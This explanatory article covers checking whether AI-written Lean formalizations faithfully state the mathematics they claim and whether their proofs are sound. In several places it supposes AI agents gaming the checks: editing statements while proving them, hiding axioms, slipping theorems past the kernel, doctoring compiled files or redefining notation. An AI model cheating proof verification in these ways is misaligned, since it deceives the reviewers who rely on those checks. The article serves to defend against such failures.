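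One of the theorems that Theo formalized shows why the order of quantifiers matters. In it, there is a constant c > 0 such that a statement involving cp/log t holds for every positive integer t, so the same c has to work for every t. If a translator put "for every t" first, c could depend on t and cancel out the logarithm, and the theorem would lose most of its content.

The same theorem has a small slip in the original. When t is 1, log t is 0, so the formula divides by zero. The Lean version adds a hypothesis that excludes this case. The paper's author almost certainly intended this hypothesis, but a reviewer who rejected every extra hypothesis would reject it. Such slips are fairly common. Zhang and colleagues collected 227 statements from four university textbooks and found 18 that were false as written or had lost necessary context when extracted.

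A library's conventions can also make a formal statement differ from the original. One of the textbook exercises asks students to prove that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. An AI agent's translation looks almost identical to the exercise. But Mathlib's inverse function has to return something for every matrix, so it returns the zero matrix when no inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every hypothesis of the translation but does not contain the identity. Three people graded the translation's faithfulness from 0 to 10, and gave it 10, 5 and 2.

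Reviewers can agree about what a formal statement means and still disagree about whether it is faithful to the original. In one exercise, the task is to prove that a certain map is an injective homomorphism. The Lean version states only that the map is injective, because the map's type in Mathlib already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Two of three reviewers rejected this translation, and the third accepted it. A team that audits many statements needs to settle such questions in advance, or its reviewers will apply different standards.

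### Testing the statement

Reading the statement closely is not enough, because an error may show up only in a particular case. Here is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem adapted from the misstatement in Buzzard's Xena post, followed by a test:

```
import Mathlib

def FermatDraft : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 2 < n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n

example : ¬ FermatDraft := fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
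```

The definition states that xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ for natural numbers x, y and z when n is greater than 2. This is false because Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The last line proves the draft false by supplying those values. Fermat's claim is about positive whole numbers, but the translation omits "positive". Adding the hypotheses 0 < x, 0 < y and 0 < z fixes it.

Lean compiles the faulty definition because a false claim can still be well-formed. Buzzard thinks that any mathematician who knows Lean would spot the error on reading the definition. The same error can be much harder to spot in a longer statement, so it is worth trying zero, one, the empty set and other extreme cases on every statement that allows them.

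The next test is whether anything satisfies the hypotheses. Consider this theorem:

```
theorem surprise (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n % 4 = 3) (h₂ : n % 2 = 0) : n = 100 := by
  omega
```

Under the first hypothesis, n leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so n is odd. Under the second, n is even. No number is both, so the theorem is vacuously true, like the Kakeya project's proposition about tubes. Lean accepts the proof, and the list of axioms contains nothing unusual. Any other conclusion, such as n = 7 or the Riemann hypothesis, could be proved from the same hypotheses.

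To test whether the hypotheses contradict each other, a reviewer can ask a prover to derive a contradiction from them alone. If it succeeds, the theorem is worthless, but if it fails, the contradiction may just be hard to find. The reviewer can also produce an example that satisfies all the hypotheses and have Lean check it, which proves that they are compatible. The example should be typical. If only the empty set or the zero function satisfies the hypotheses, they are compatible, but the theorem covers none of the cases anyone cares about.

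The last test is to prove facts that should hold if the definitions are right. Good tests include cases that a definition should exclude. For example, the earlier faulty definition of a prime number, which counts 1 as prime, would pass a test that 2 is prime but fail a test that 1 is not.

Theo runs tests like these before it uses a new definition in a theorem. One agent lists well-known properties of the concept, and other agents write competing definitions and try to prove the properties for each. The system ranks the definitions by the share of properties proved, how faithful an AI judges them to be, and length, and starts again if none is good enough. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues compare this to unit testing. A proof can fail even when the definition is right, because the definition is awkward to work with or the prover is too weak.

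### A successful proof as evidence

Proving a formal statement also tests it. The faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false, so anyone who tried to prove it would eventually discover the mistake. Similarly, Buzzard thinks the proof by Axiom's system is by far the strongest evidence that the statement of the classification of finite simple groups is right.

His argument works well for that theorem. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If someone had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and the kernel would have rejected every attempted proof. But a proof doesn't rule out a faulty definition that adds extra groups to the list, because the theorem would then be weaker but still true, and the kernel would accept the proof.

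How much a proof should raise someone's confidence in the statement depends on a ratio:

odds of faithfulness after the proof = odds before × P(proof | faithful) / P(proof | unfaithful)

Mathematicians already accepted the classification, so a faithful version was bound to have a proof, and most mistakes in defining the groups would have made the statement false. The ratio is therefore large. For an open conjecture, nobody knows whether the faithful version has a proof that AI can find, and a mistake may have made the problem much easier. The ratio can then fall below 1, which makes the proof a reason to doubt that the statement says what was meant. The ratio also falls if agents could edit the statement while trying to prove it.

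A failed proof attempt can also reveal a faulty formal statement. Wang and colleagues tested their system on FATE-H, a set of 100 algebra problems already stated in Lean, and it solved 96. When they investigated the other four, they found that one had an inconsistent formal statement that nobody could have proved. The frontier models they had used to check the statements, including GPT-5.2 Pro, had not detected the inconsistency.

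### Back-translation and AI judges

AI can do some of the reading. In back-translation, a model that has not seen the source translates the Lean statement into ordinary language, and a person or another model compares the result with the source. This lets a mathematician who can't read Lean help with the audit. An AI judge can also compare the Lean directly with the source and give a verdict or a grade.

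Theo uses both methods, each with two different models, so every statement gets four checks. Another agent then decides whether each reported discrepancy is genuine, and a single confirmed error is enough to reject the statement. A small program first removes the comments from the Lean code, because AI systems usually write comments that explain what the code is meant to do, and a judge that reads them may accept the explanation without checking it against the code. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues still had human experts check the statements for all seven research papers.

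Even with comments removed, the names of definitions can still mislead a judge. A back-translation of the matrix exercise would probably use "inverse" wherever the Lean code does, and so match the textbook. It would reveal the problem only if the model also mentioned Mathlib's convention.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well AI judges agree with people. They had several AI systems translate the 227 textbook statements into Lean. A translation passed if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. One system was an agent running GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 198 of the 227 statements (87%), but only 131 (58%) passed.

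Four human reviewers then checked the judges in three audits. All four had graduate training in mathematics or computer science, and two had co-written the paper.

| Translations reviewed | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the agent's translations that passed | One expert | 67 of 70 faithful |
| All the agent's translations that compiled but didn't pass | Three, blinded | 54 of 67 unfaithful |
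| Random sample from the prover Aristotle | Three, blinded | Judges and human majority agreed on 54 of 59 |

The judges rarely passed an unfaithful translation, but about a fifth of the agent's translations that they rejected were faithful. If the error rate in the first sample holds for everything that passed, about 60 of the agent's 198 compiling translations (roughly 30%) were unfaithful. Compiling was therefore poor evidence that this agent's translations were faithful.

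Lean's error messages were partly responsible for translations that compiled but failed the judges. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 passed. When it could read the error messages and try again, 203 compiled and 127 passed, so the number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76. The agent was fixing the errors Lean reported, and Lean doesn't report a missing hypothesis. Among runs with access to error messages, 83% of those that took one or two steps passed, compared with 12% of those that took 19 to 24. A reviewer who is short of time could start with the statements that took the most steps.

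The human reviewers were not fully reliable either. In the second audit, one judged 22 of the 67 rejected translations faithful, while another judged 8 of 62 faithful. Later checks with Lean showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations across the audits.

### Better translators and older judges

Newer models translate these statements much better. In the same study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had one attempt at every statement, without tools. Of their translations, 94% and 96% compiled, respectively, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83% for each model. The rate for GPT-5.2's own single attempts was 21%. The textbooks are public, so the statements may have been in the newer models' training data.

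GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of Zhang and colleagues' compiling translations. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review these rejections, and the two models attributed only 4 to translation errors, most of the rest to mistakes by GPT-5.2, and some to defective textbook statements. The review is imperfect, since it missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed in an earlier test, and Opus was partly reviewing its own work. But in nine cases GPT-5.2's mistake doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, because it gave different grades to two translations that Lean proved equivalent.

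A judge's rejections become less informative as the translator improves, even if the judge stays exactly the same. Suppose that a fraction e of the compiling translations are unfaithful, that the judge wrongly accepts a fraction m of those, and that it wrongly rejects a fraction f of the faithful ones. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose a judge misses 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones. If the translator is wrong 30% of the time, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors, but if it is wrong 1% of the time, only 8% are. A reviewer who keeps the same judge after the translator improves this much will therefore mostly check false alarms.

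Under the same assumptions, the share of accepted translations that are unfaithful falls from about 4.5% to about 0.1%. But this assumes that the judge still catches 90% of the errors, and the few errors that a strong translator makes may be the subtle ones that a judge misses. We can't tell from the study, because nobody reviewed the accepted translations from the newer models. The study also included no research-level mathematics, and the agent was told not to invent definitions, so the results give little idea of how well AI judges would do on 5,600 lines of definitions for the simple groups.

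### Why the judge and the author may make the same mistake

Adding a second AI judge helps less than one might expect. Across all the systems that Zhang and colleagues compared, GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 translations, and Gemini also accepted 1,309 of them. This agreement is weaker evidence that the translations were right than it would be if the judges' errors were independent. Different language models tend to make the same errors, probably because they are trained on much of the same text, and a model that writes a statement may make the same mistakes as the model that judges it.

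For example, one Lean translation of a textbook exercise uses Mathlib's `HasSum` to say that a series of real numbers converges. `HasSum` requires the terms to add up to the same total in any order, though its name suggests an ordinary sum. This excludes series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, whose sum depends on the order of the terms. The Lean theorem therefore covers fewer series than the textbook's. Both AI judges and two of the three people accepted it.

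For this reason, Wang and colleagues made human review the deciding test. A domain expert compares every theorem with the passage it came from and accepts it only if the two are mathematically equivalent. Any statement that fails is excluded from the evaluation. AI reviewers may help decide what to look at first, but their approval doesn't count, because they may approve the same subtle errors that the AI author made.

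It is hard to tell how well this rule worked in practice. All 875 statements passed, and the auditors didn't change any of them. Of these, 339 came from a real analysis textbook by Jiří Lebl, which also supplied 48 of the statements in *Beyond Compilation*. There, human reviewers found that the agent's versions of at least 15 of the 48 compiled but were unfaithful. The two projects used different systems, so M2F may have written much better statements, or its auditors may have been more lenient. Wang and colleagues kept no record of each statement's audit in their early runs and don't report how often auditors disagreed, so an outsider can't tell which explanation is right. A log with the reviewer's name, the verdict and the reason for each statement would have taken little work and made the result far more convincing.

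Lean can help make the judgment more independent of the author. If two people, or a person and an AI system, formalize the same claim without seeing each other's work, a prover can try to show that the two versions are equivalent by proving that each implies the other. If it succeeds, any error must be in both. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 183 pairs of AI translations that their judges had accepted. Lean certified 113 pairs as equivalent, including 67 that expressed the claim in different ways. The other 70 remained undecided, because failing to find a proof of equivalence does not show that two statements differ. The method works best when a person writes one version before looking at the AI's, since two AI systems could easily both use `HasSum`.

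## Choosing tools that show reviewers what to read

A statement audit starts with finding the definitions behind a theorem, which is hard to do by hand in a large project. One of the papers in OpenAI's October release proves the existence of a certain two-dimensional shape glued together from triangles. The main theorem in its Lean code is essentially one line, `theorem main : MainStatement`, so a reviewer has to look up `MainStatement`, which is defined as the existence of a `FiniteComplex` with certain properties. A `FiniteComplex` can have any dimension, and none of the properties requires the dimension to be two, so the Lean theorem is weaker than the paper's result.

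OpenAI discloses this omission in its notes on the formalization. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI reviewer with access to the whole project still missed it. The reviewer concentrated on details of the proof and concluded that the theorem matched the paper. The files behind the theorem contain 4,550 declarations (named definitions, theorems and so on), but only 24 determine what the theorem means.

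LeanTrace, a tool by the same researchers, finds these declarations by unfolding the statement's definitions until it reaches Mathlib. Across 201 main results from the October release, the median statement depends on 17 declarations from its own project, and the maximum is 1,041. Once a tool has produced these lists, most are short enough for a person to read.

A reviewer also needs the matching passage of the paper next to the Lean code, and a record of what other people have already checked. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) warns that a collection of favourable reports can make a result look more settled than it is. Readers need to know which arguments the reviewers reconstructed, which results they accepted from the literature and which questions are still open. A good record gives the reviewer's verdict and reasons, and identifies the exact version of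 the statement and its definitions so that the verdict can expire if either changes. It should keep the verdict on the statement separate from the status of the proof, since either can have problems when the other does not.

### Blueprints

Large Lean projects used blueprints to link informal mathematics to Lean long before these tools existed. Many use leanblueprint, by the mathematician Patrick Massot. The author writes the argument in LaTeX, the usual typesetting system for mathematics, and adds three commands. As Reservoir's *Lean Blueprint for STIR Verification* explains, `\lean` gives the name of the matching Lean declaration, `\leanok` marks a statement or proof as fully formalized, and `\uses` lists the items it depends on. The software turns this into a graph with one node per item. A node darkens once the item and everything it depends on are complete, and an orange border marks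 an item that isn't ready to formalize (Massot, 2024).

People deliberately write the `\uses` links by hand. In a discussion between Han, Commelin and Massot (2023), Massot called the absence of automatic links a very important feature, and Commelin wanted one explicit source of truth for the dependencies. But links written by hand go out of date. In *LeanArchitect*, Zhu, Monticone and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that works out the links from the Lean code and checks each proof for `sorry`. When they converted five existing projects, they found missing links, nodes that nothing used, and Mathlib theorems that nobody had marked as such.

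A graph written by hand shows how a mathematician expects the argument to go, while one extracted from the code shows what the Lean proof used. A difference between the two can reveal a wrong statement. In a project on the prime number theorem, Terence Tao noticed that the AI-written proof of one lemma, Erdős 392, did not use the surrounding lemmas. The lemma's Lean statement turned out to be wrong. e-vergo's *ci action overview* documents a tool that automatically looks for disconnected parts of the graph, and it presents this check as part of a guarantee of soundness. That claim is too strong. A disconnected node is a good reason to reread the statement, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because an AI system may have found a legitimate shortcut.

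None of the colours means that anyone has compared the Lean statement with the text. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), about a result in quantum computing, includes a procedure for doing this. For each node that is missing or not yet green, the auditor compares the paper, the blueprint and the Lean declaration, and classifies any problem. For example, an "unlinked" statement is faithful but the blueprint doesn't point to it, while an "unfaithful" one has extra hypotheses, changed quantifiers or a weaker conclusion. Green nodes aren't compared, so an unfaithful statement in one could go unnoticed unless the procedure's separate search for suspicious words, such as "bridge" and "residual", happened to find it.

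### Shortening the reading list

Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, present a viewer for a project's dependency graph. Its main feature is an algorithm, Lean Compass, that removes everything that cannot affect the meaning of a chosen theorem. Here is a small example, using the definition of a prime number from earlier:

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < n ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < n → ¬ d ∣ n

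theorem two_le (n : Nat) (h : IsPrime n) : 2 ≤ n := h.1

theorem prime_pos (n : Nat) (h : IsPrime n) : 0 < n := by
  have := two_le n h
  omega
```

The statement of `prime_pos` uses `IsPrime`, so a mistake in `IsPrime` would change what the theorem means. Only the proof uses `two_le`, and the kernel checks the proof, so a reviewer who wants to know what the theorem means can skip `two_le`.

Every Lean declaration of this kind has a type and a value. A theorem's type is its statement, and its value is its proof. For a definition, most of the meaning may be in the value. The type of `IsPrime` shows only that it turns a natural number into a claim, while the value contains everything about divisibility. Lean Compass therefore ignores the values of theorems but keeps the values of definitions. It has five steps:

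1. List every theorem, definition and axiom in the project, leaving out Mathlib and Lean's standard library.
2. Draw an arrow from each item to everything that its type or value mentions, and note which arrows come only from the value.
3. Delete the arrows that come only from a theorem's value, which is its proof.
4. Start at the theorem under review and follow the remaining arrows until they lead to nothing new.
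5. Add every axiom in the project.

For `prime_pos`, this leaves the theorem itself and `IsPrime`. Yanahama and Sannai argue that the theorem means what it should if every item on the list and Mathlib's definitions do. The argument doesn't extend to the lemmas the algorithm removed, so anyone who wants to reuse one has to run the algorithm again with that lemma as the target.

One of the test projects constructs Brownian motion, a mathematical model of continuous random movement. Its main theorem is that the process it constructs really is a Brownian motion. Before pruning, 227 nodes are reachable from this theorem. Lean Compass leaves 14, including the theorem itself, which is a reduction of 93.8%. The full test covered 38 theorems in six projects:

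| Project | Nodes before | Nodes left | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 213–315 | 1–2 | 99% |
| Carleson's theorem (Fourier series) | 885–1,963 | 5–105 | 96% |
| Brownian motion | 46–227 | 2–14 | 94% |
| PhysLib (theoretical physics) | 29–337 | 11–94 | 69% |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Buzzard's project) | 4–31 | 1–16 | 60% |
| XMSS (cryptography) | 9–45 | 8–22 | 27% |

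The reduction is large when most of the nodes are lemmas and small when most are definitions. But the number of nodes left is a better guide to the remaining work than the percentage removed. The cryptography project has the smallest reduction, yet its longest list has only 22 nodes. Two of the theorems in the Carleson project still have 105 nodes after reductions of about 90%.

Even the number of nodes is only a rough guide, since some definitions take much longer to check than others. Yanahama and Sannai tested the algorithm only on repositories and did not measure how much time it saves a reviewer. The algorithm also deletes the kind of link that exposed the error in Erdős 392, so it is worth looking at the full graph before relying on the short list.

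### Finding out which results a project covers

Lean Atlas requires someone to choose a theorem first. But a reader with a long paper and a Lean repository may not know which of the paper's results the code covers. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that starts from the paper instead.

It extracts every definition, lemma and theorem from the paper's LaTeX source. For each one, a conventional search by text and names picks the 20 most likely Lean declarations. A language model classifies each candidate as equivalent to the paper's version, a partial match or neither. Separately, an ordinary program follows the matching declaration's dependencies and looks for `sorry`. The model doesn't receive the result of this check and can't overrule it, so it can mislabel a statement but can't make an unfinished proof count as complete.

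Fixed rules combine the two answers into one of five states:

| State | What LeanTrail found | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Formalized | An equivalent Lean statement with a complete proof | Confirm the match |
| Statement only | An equivalent Lean statement without a confirmed complete proof | Finish the proof |
| Partial | A version that differs in some important way | Repair the statement |
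| Blueprint only | An equivalent blueprint entry but no matching Lean | Write the Lean |
| Missing | No match | Start from the paper |

A project on sets of numbers with no three evenly spaced members shows why the states are useful. In Theorem 1 of the paper, a single constant has to work in every case, but the Lean version lets it depend on other quantities, so the theorem is marked Partial. Lemma 7 is stated faithfully, but at least one of its dependencies contains a `sorry`, so it is marked Statement only. Proposition 19 exists only in the blueprint. A progress bar would count all three as unfinished without showing that each needs different work.

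To test LeanTrail, two annotators agreed on the correct state for 98 items from three projects. LeanTrail assigned the right state to 91.8% of them on average with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. The task is harder than these figures suggest, because 50 of the items were Missing and both models recognized every one. On the 35 items that were at least partly formalized, accuracy was 77% with Gemini and 79% with GPT-6 Sol.

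Over three runs, LeanTrail with Gemini labeled 22 items Formalized, and 4 of those labels were wrong. With GPT-6 Sol, none of the Formalized labels were wrong, but LeanTrail gave the label to only 11 of the 21 items that deserved it. A missing label wastes a reviewer's time, while a wrong one could lead someone to rely on an unfaithful statement. Venturim and colleagues advise having a person confirm every Formalized label.

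Another gap is that the proof check looks only for `sorry`, so it would count a proof as complete even if it rested on an axiom such as 2 = 3. The detailed evidence for some items lists the axioms, however. The annotators supplied the correct answers but did not test the interface, so it isn't known whether LeanTrail helps people review faster or better.

### Recording what people have checked

Garg (2026) describes *EconCSLib*, a library of AI-written formalizations of papers in economics and computation, and a dashboard for reviewing them. Each paper gets a short Lean file that contains only its definitions and theorem statements. For every entry in the file, the dashboard shows the paper's text, the Lean statement, an AI back-translation, and a second model's verdict on whether the back-translation agrees with the paper. It also stores the reviewer's decision on each entry.

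The reviewer then records whether the Lean statement matches. The repository stores the reviewer's username, the time, any comments and a hash of the statement, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the statement does. The audit labels are "match", "uncertain", "mismatch", "missing" and "stale". A review becomes stale when its hash differs from the current statement's hash.

People have hardly used this part of the system. In July 2026 the library had 24 papers, four of them only partly formalized, and nearly a million lines of Lean. Its status table listed 865 statements for human review. People had reviewed 10 of them, all from the same paper, and marked 2 as uncertain. Garg calls human checking the main bottleneck. AI judges have done the rest of the reviewing, and Garg warns that they may repeat the mistakes of the agents that wrote the Lean.

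The two uncertain entries show a limit of reviewing one statement at a time. In one, the theorem is that a function is convex, and the Lean statement uses the library's own definition, `JensenConvex`. The entry looks right, but it is correct only if `JensenConvex` is defined correctly. A hash of only the theorem's text would not change if someone edited that definition. The Overleaf add-on by Patel and colleagues would catch the edit because it also tracks what the theorem imports from the project.

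Garg wants researchers who don't know Lean to be able to use the library. These users can't check the Lean statement directly, so they must rely on the back-translation. Garg could not tell whether one of the library's definitions correctly describes Thompson sampling, a standard method for making choices while learning from the results.

*KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) gives the reviewer a more specific list of tasks. The system checks the proofs in statistics papers. Its AI agents compare each Lean statement with the paper before trying to prove it, and the system then fingerprints the statement to reveal any later change. If a proof uses a result from another paper, KAPPA lists that result as a named hypothesis on a worksheet for a person to check. It also writes a report for the paper's authors, which an independent agent compares with the stored records. In a demonstration on a note with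 only two lemmas, this agent found nine problems in the report's first draft, including a suggested correction that no reviewer had made. Even a very short AI-written summary therefore needs links to the evidence behind it.

### Grading each claim

Many projects report progress as the number of theorems proved, which can be misleading. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, propose grading each claim on a scale from 0 to 4:

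| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | An informal claim and proof |
| 1 | A Lean statement that compiles, with `sorry` or an added axiom in place of a proof |
| 2 | A main proof with no gaps of its own, though it may rely on unfinished lemmas |
| 3 | A complete proof that uses only the standard axioms, in a build that other people can reproduce |
| 4 | A version that meets Mathlib's standards, with a maintainer's approval |

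Each claim gets two grades on this scale. The technical level depends on the state of the proof. The credited level also depends on whether the statement is faithful, which a person has to judge:

credited level = min(technical level, statement cap, caps of any unfinished lemmas)

The cap is 4 for a faithful statement, 2 for a special case with fixed constants, and 0 for a statement that is weaker in some other way or isn't comparable with the source. Finished lemmas don't need a cap, because the kernel has already checked that the main theorem follows.

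Mickus and Petkevičius use the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for non-negative a and b as an example. It reaches level 1 when someone states it in Lean with `sorry` in place of the proof. At level 2, the main proof is complete but relies on an unproved lemma, (√a − √b)² ≥ 0. Proving the lemma brings the theorem to level 3. If an AI system proved the inequality only when a and b are at least 1, the technical level would still be 3, but the credited level would be 0.

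They then audited ten missions, or target theorems, in a public effort to prove that computers can multiply whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps. The platform marked 254 of the 289 entries, or 88%, as proved. It also marked five of the ten missions as proved, but only three of these received a credited level of 3. The other two covered only special cases and received 2. In a separate session on one of the unfinished missions, an AI agent proved 21 theorems, none of which helped close the remaining gap.

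The two grades are more informative than a count of proved theorems, but some of the rules are debatable. A special case is capped at 2 while a theorem with an extra hypothesis gets 0, even though fixing a constant is also a kind of extra hypothesis. The three most ambitious missions also received 0, because the proposals behind their unconditional targets relied on five unproved assumptions. A reader who sees only the 0 can't tell which problem caused it. Level 4 measures how well a proof fits into a library, so a proof can stay at level 3 even if nobody doubts that it is correct. Mickus and Petkevičius would give the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis a 3.

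One person judged all the statements in the audit, so nobody knows how often two auditors would agree. The audit also relied on the platform's own checks of the proofs.

### What the tools can miss

| Tool | Evidence so far | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| LeanArchitect | Conversion of five projects and use in one active project | An unfaithful statement with a complete proof |
| Lean Atlas | Node counts for 38 theorems | A problem with a Mathlib definition or how the theorem uses it |
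| LeanTrail | 98 items with known answers | A mismatch that the AI judge overlooks, or an added axiom |
| EconCSLib dashboard | 10 of 865 statements reviewed by people, with no measure of accuracy | An error in a shared definition, or one that the back-translation hides |
| ProofVMM | One auditor and ten missions | Whatever the auditor overlooks |

Lean Atlas and LeanTrace both stop tracing dependencies at Mathlib, which keeps their reading lists short but also hides some errors. Of 200 statements that Shen and colleagues took from Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 64 use no definitions from the project itself, but each of these still refers to between 4 and 130 library declarations. A statement with an empty reading list therefore still needs checking. Mathlib's definitions have been carefully reviewed, so the statement is more likely to misuse a correct definition than to rely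 on a wrong one, as in the earlier exercise about matrix inverses.

Some errors involve only familiar definitions. During the AI session on multiplication, the agent wrote `(12 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 7)`, intending the seventh root of 12. Lean treated `1 / 7` as natural-number division, which gives 0, so the expression equals 1. No dependency graph would highlight this error, and a back-translation could easily describe the expression as a seventh root. Mickus and Petkevičius recommend that tools flag risky patterns like this before a person starts reading.

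None of these tools has been tested in a controlled study with human reviewers. Shen and colleagues have assembled 501 statements and plan to compare AI reviews based on the statement alone, the whole project and LeanTrace's list. The reference answers so far also come from a model. To study human reviewers, researchers could plant errors in some statements and measure how many the reviewers find, how long they take and whether the tool makes them overconfident.

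Until someone runs such a study, the choice has to depend on the task. For a single important theorem, Lean Atlas or LeanTrace can produce the reading list, and someone who knows Lean should read the listed code instead of a summary. For a paper with many results, LeanTrail can first show which ones have a plausible Lean version. In both cases, it is worth storing each human decision with a hash of the statement and of every definition on its reading list, so that the next reviewer can see which of them have changed.

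## Running the checks on a finished proof

Once a reviewer has approved a statement, software can do most of the remaining work. The reviewer builds the project in a sandbox, looks for placeholders, lists the axioms, compares the proved theorem with a separately written copy of the statement, and replays the proof in external checkers. Each step can catch a kind of bad proof that the others miss.

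A proof needs more or fewer of these steps depending on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference arranges the checks in four levels, from the lowest, for someone writing an honest proof in an editor, to the highest, for someone judging a proof that may be meant to deceive.

| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | Detects errors and placeholders in the theorem's own proof | Placeholders in earlier lemmas, added axioms |
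| List of axioms | Detects placeholders and added axioms anywhere in the proof | Theorems that never went through the kernel |
| Replay of the compiled files | Detects most theorems that bypassed the kernel | Doctored compiled files, changed notation, kernel bugs |
| `comparator` with several kernels | Detects changed statements, malicious code and bugs that affect only some kernels | A wrong statement in the reviewer's own file, a bug that all the kernels share |

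The manual recommends the fourth level for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. But it also describes this level as necessary only in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. Either piece of advice could apply to an ordinary AI-written proof. Breitner, who created one of the external checkers, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. Even so, there is little reason to use a weaker check on a project of ordinary size, because the strictest one now takes a single command once the statement file is ready.

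### Building in a sandbox

Compiling a Lean project means running its code. Authors can write their own proof commands, which can do anything on the computer that the user's account can. When Buzzard received the Fermat proof, he put it in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to the rest of the machine. He explained on his Xena blog that AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

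Malicious code in a proof could also alter the reviewer's copy of the statement during compilation. Lean's *Comparator*, the documentation for the tool in the table's last row, lists the assumptions behind the tool's guarantee. One is that the reviewer has not already compiled the untrusted proof. Opening a Lean file in an editor usually compiles it, so a reviewer who has already browsed a suspect project should run the final checks on a clean machine.

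A build can also fail for reasons unrelated to the proof. When Artificial Wasteland rechecked 26 of its own Lean files, six kernels accepted all of them, but two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean. In the Fermat project, moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 required changes to 26% of the 29,511 proof files, according to figures Claude compiled for Anthropic. The reviewer should build with the version of Lean the project specifies and record that version.

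A successful build establishes little by itself. The false version of Fermat's Last Theorem in the earlier example compiles, and so does a proof that consists of `sorry`.

### Placeholders and axioms

Searching the source files for `sorry` is quick, but the word may appear in a harmless comment, and a custom command can insert a placeholder without using the word. The placeholder may also be some distance from the theorem:

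```
theorem helper (x y : Nat) : x + y = y + x := by
  sorry

theorem add_swap (x y : Nat) : x + y = y + x := helper x y

#print axioms add_swap
```

The blue check marks appear next to `add_swap` because its own proof is complete. Lean prints a warning about `helper`, but in a project with thousands of files a reader can easily miss it. The last line follows the dependencies and lists `sorryAx`, the axiom Lean uses for every missing proof.

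The axiom list for a complete proof should contain only the three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. A name containing `_native` means that Lean ran a compiled calculation and accepted the answer, so the proof also depends on Lean's compiler. External checkers can't verify such a step because they have no access to the compiler. Any other name is an axiom that somebody added, and the reviewer has to judge it as part of the statement.

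The list of axioms can change even if nobody edits the proof. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that depends on two axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and three under 4.36.0, because the newer release finds a different proof of a routine fact. The extra axiom is `Classical.choice`, so the change is harmless, but it could alarm someone who compared the two lists without checking the Lean versions.

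An author who wants to cheat can keep a theorem off the list of axioms by using Lean's low-level functions to add it to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. `lean4checker` deals with this by replaying every proof in the compiled files through the kernel. But it doesn't check that the files have the right structure, so a determined attacker could supply a doctored one.

### Matching the theorem to a separate statement

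In September 2025, the usual way to check a large AI-written proof was to compile it, list its axioms and replay it. In *Checking large AI generated projects*, a discussion on Lean's forum about Math Inc.'s proof of the prime number theorem, Rute (2025) argued that none of these steps would reveal redefined notation or a change in how Lean displays a theorem. Rute recommended SafeVerify, which compared the finished theorem with a reference copy in another file. At the time, SafeVerify worked only on single files and did not check what those files imported.

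The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), which develops Lean, built `comparator` to do this for whole projects, originally for AI mathematics competitions. The reviewer writes a challenge file containing the statement and a placeholder:

```
theorem add_swap (x y : Nat) : x + y = y + x := by
  sorry
```

The other party supplies a solution file containing a theorem with the same name and a complete proof. The tool builds and exports both files in a sandbox, then compares the two statements and every definition they use, directly or indirectly. It also checks that the solution uses only axioms the reviewer has permitted, and replays the solution through the kernel.

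The earlier version of `add_swap` that assumed its own conclusion would pass every kernel but fail the comparison, because it proves a different theorem. A solution that changed the meaning of `+` would fail for the same reason.

The comparison is only as good as the challenge file. Someone has to read the challenge if the proof's author supplied it, and first audit any definitions it imports from the project. The Lean file for the paper on Lech's conjecture is in a folder called `ComparatorChallenges`, but a successful run against that file would confirm only the corollary it states, not the conjecture.

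When a challenge asks for an answer as well as a proof, Lean's documentation requires a person or another program to check the answer, in addition to the check by `comparator`. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. It leaves a definition, `Answer`, for the solver to fill in, and requires a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when `Answer` does. The solver is supposed to write "true" or "false", but can define `Answer` as the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof is then trivial, and `comparator` accepts it.

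When the statement is fixed in advance, no one has to judge each solution. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization, new problems get careful review, but solutions are accepted automatically once they pass `comparator`.

### Replaying an exported proof

To use an external checker, the reviewer exports the proof to a data file that contains the definitions, statements and proof expressions. Nothing in this file runs as code, so a malicious command in the source can't interfere with the checker.

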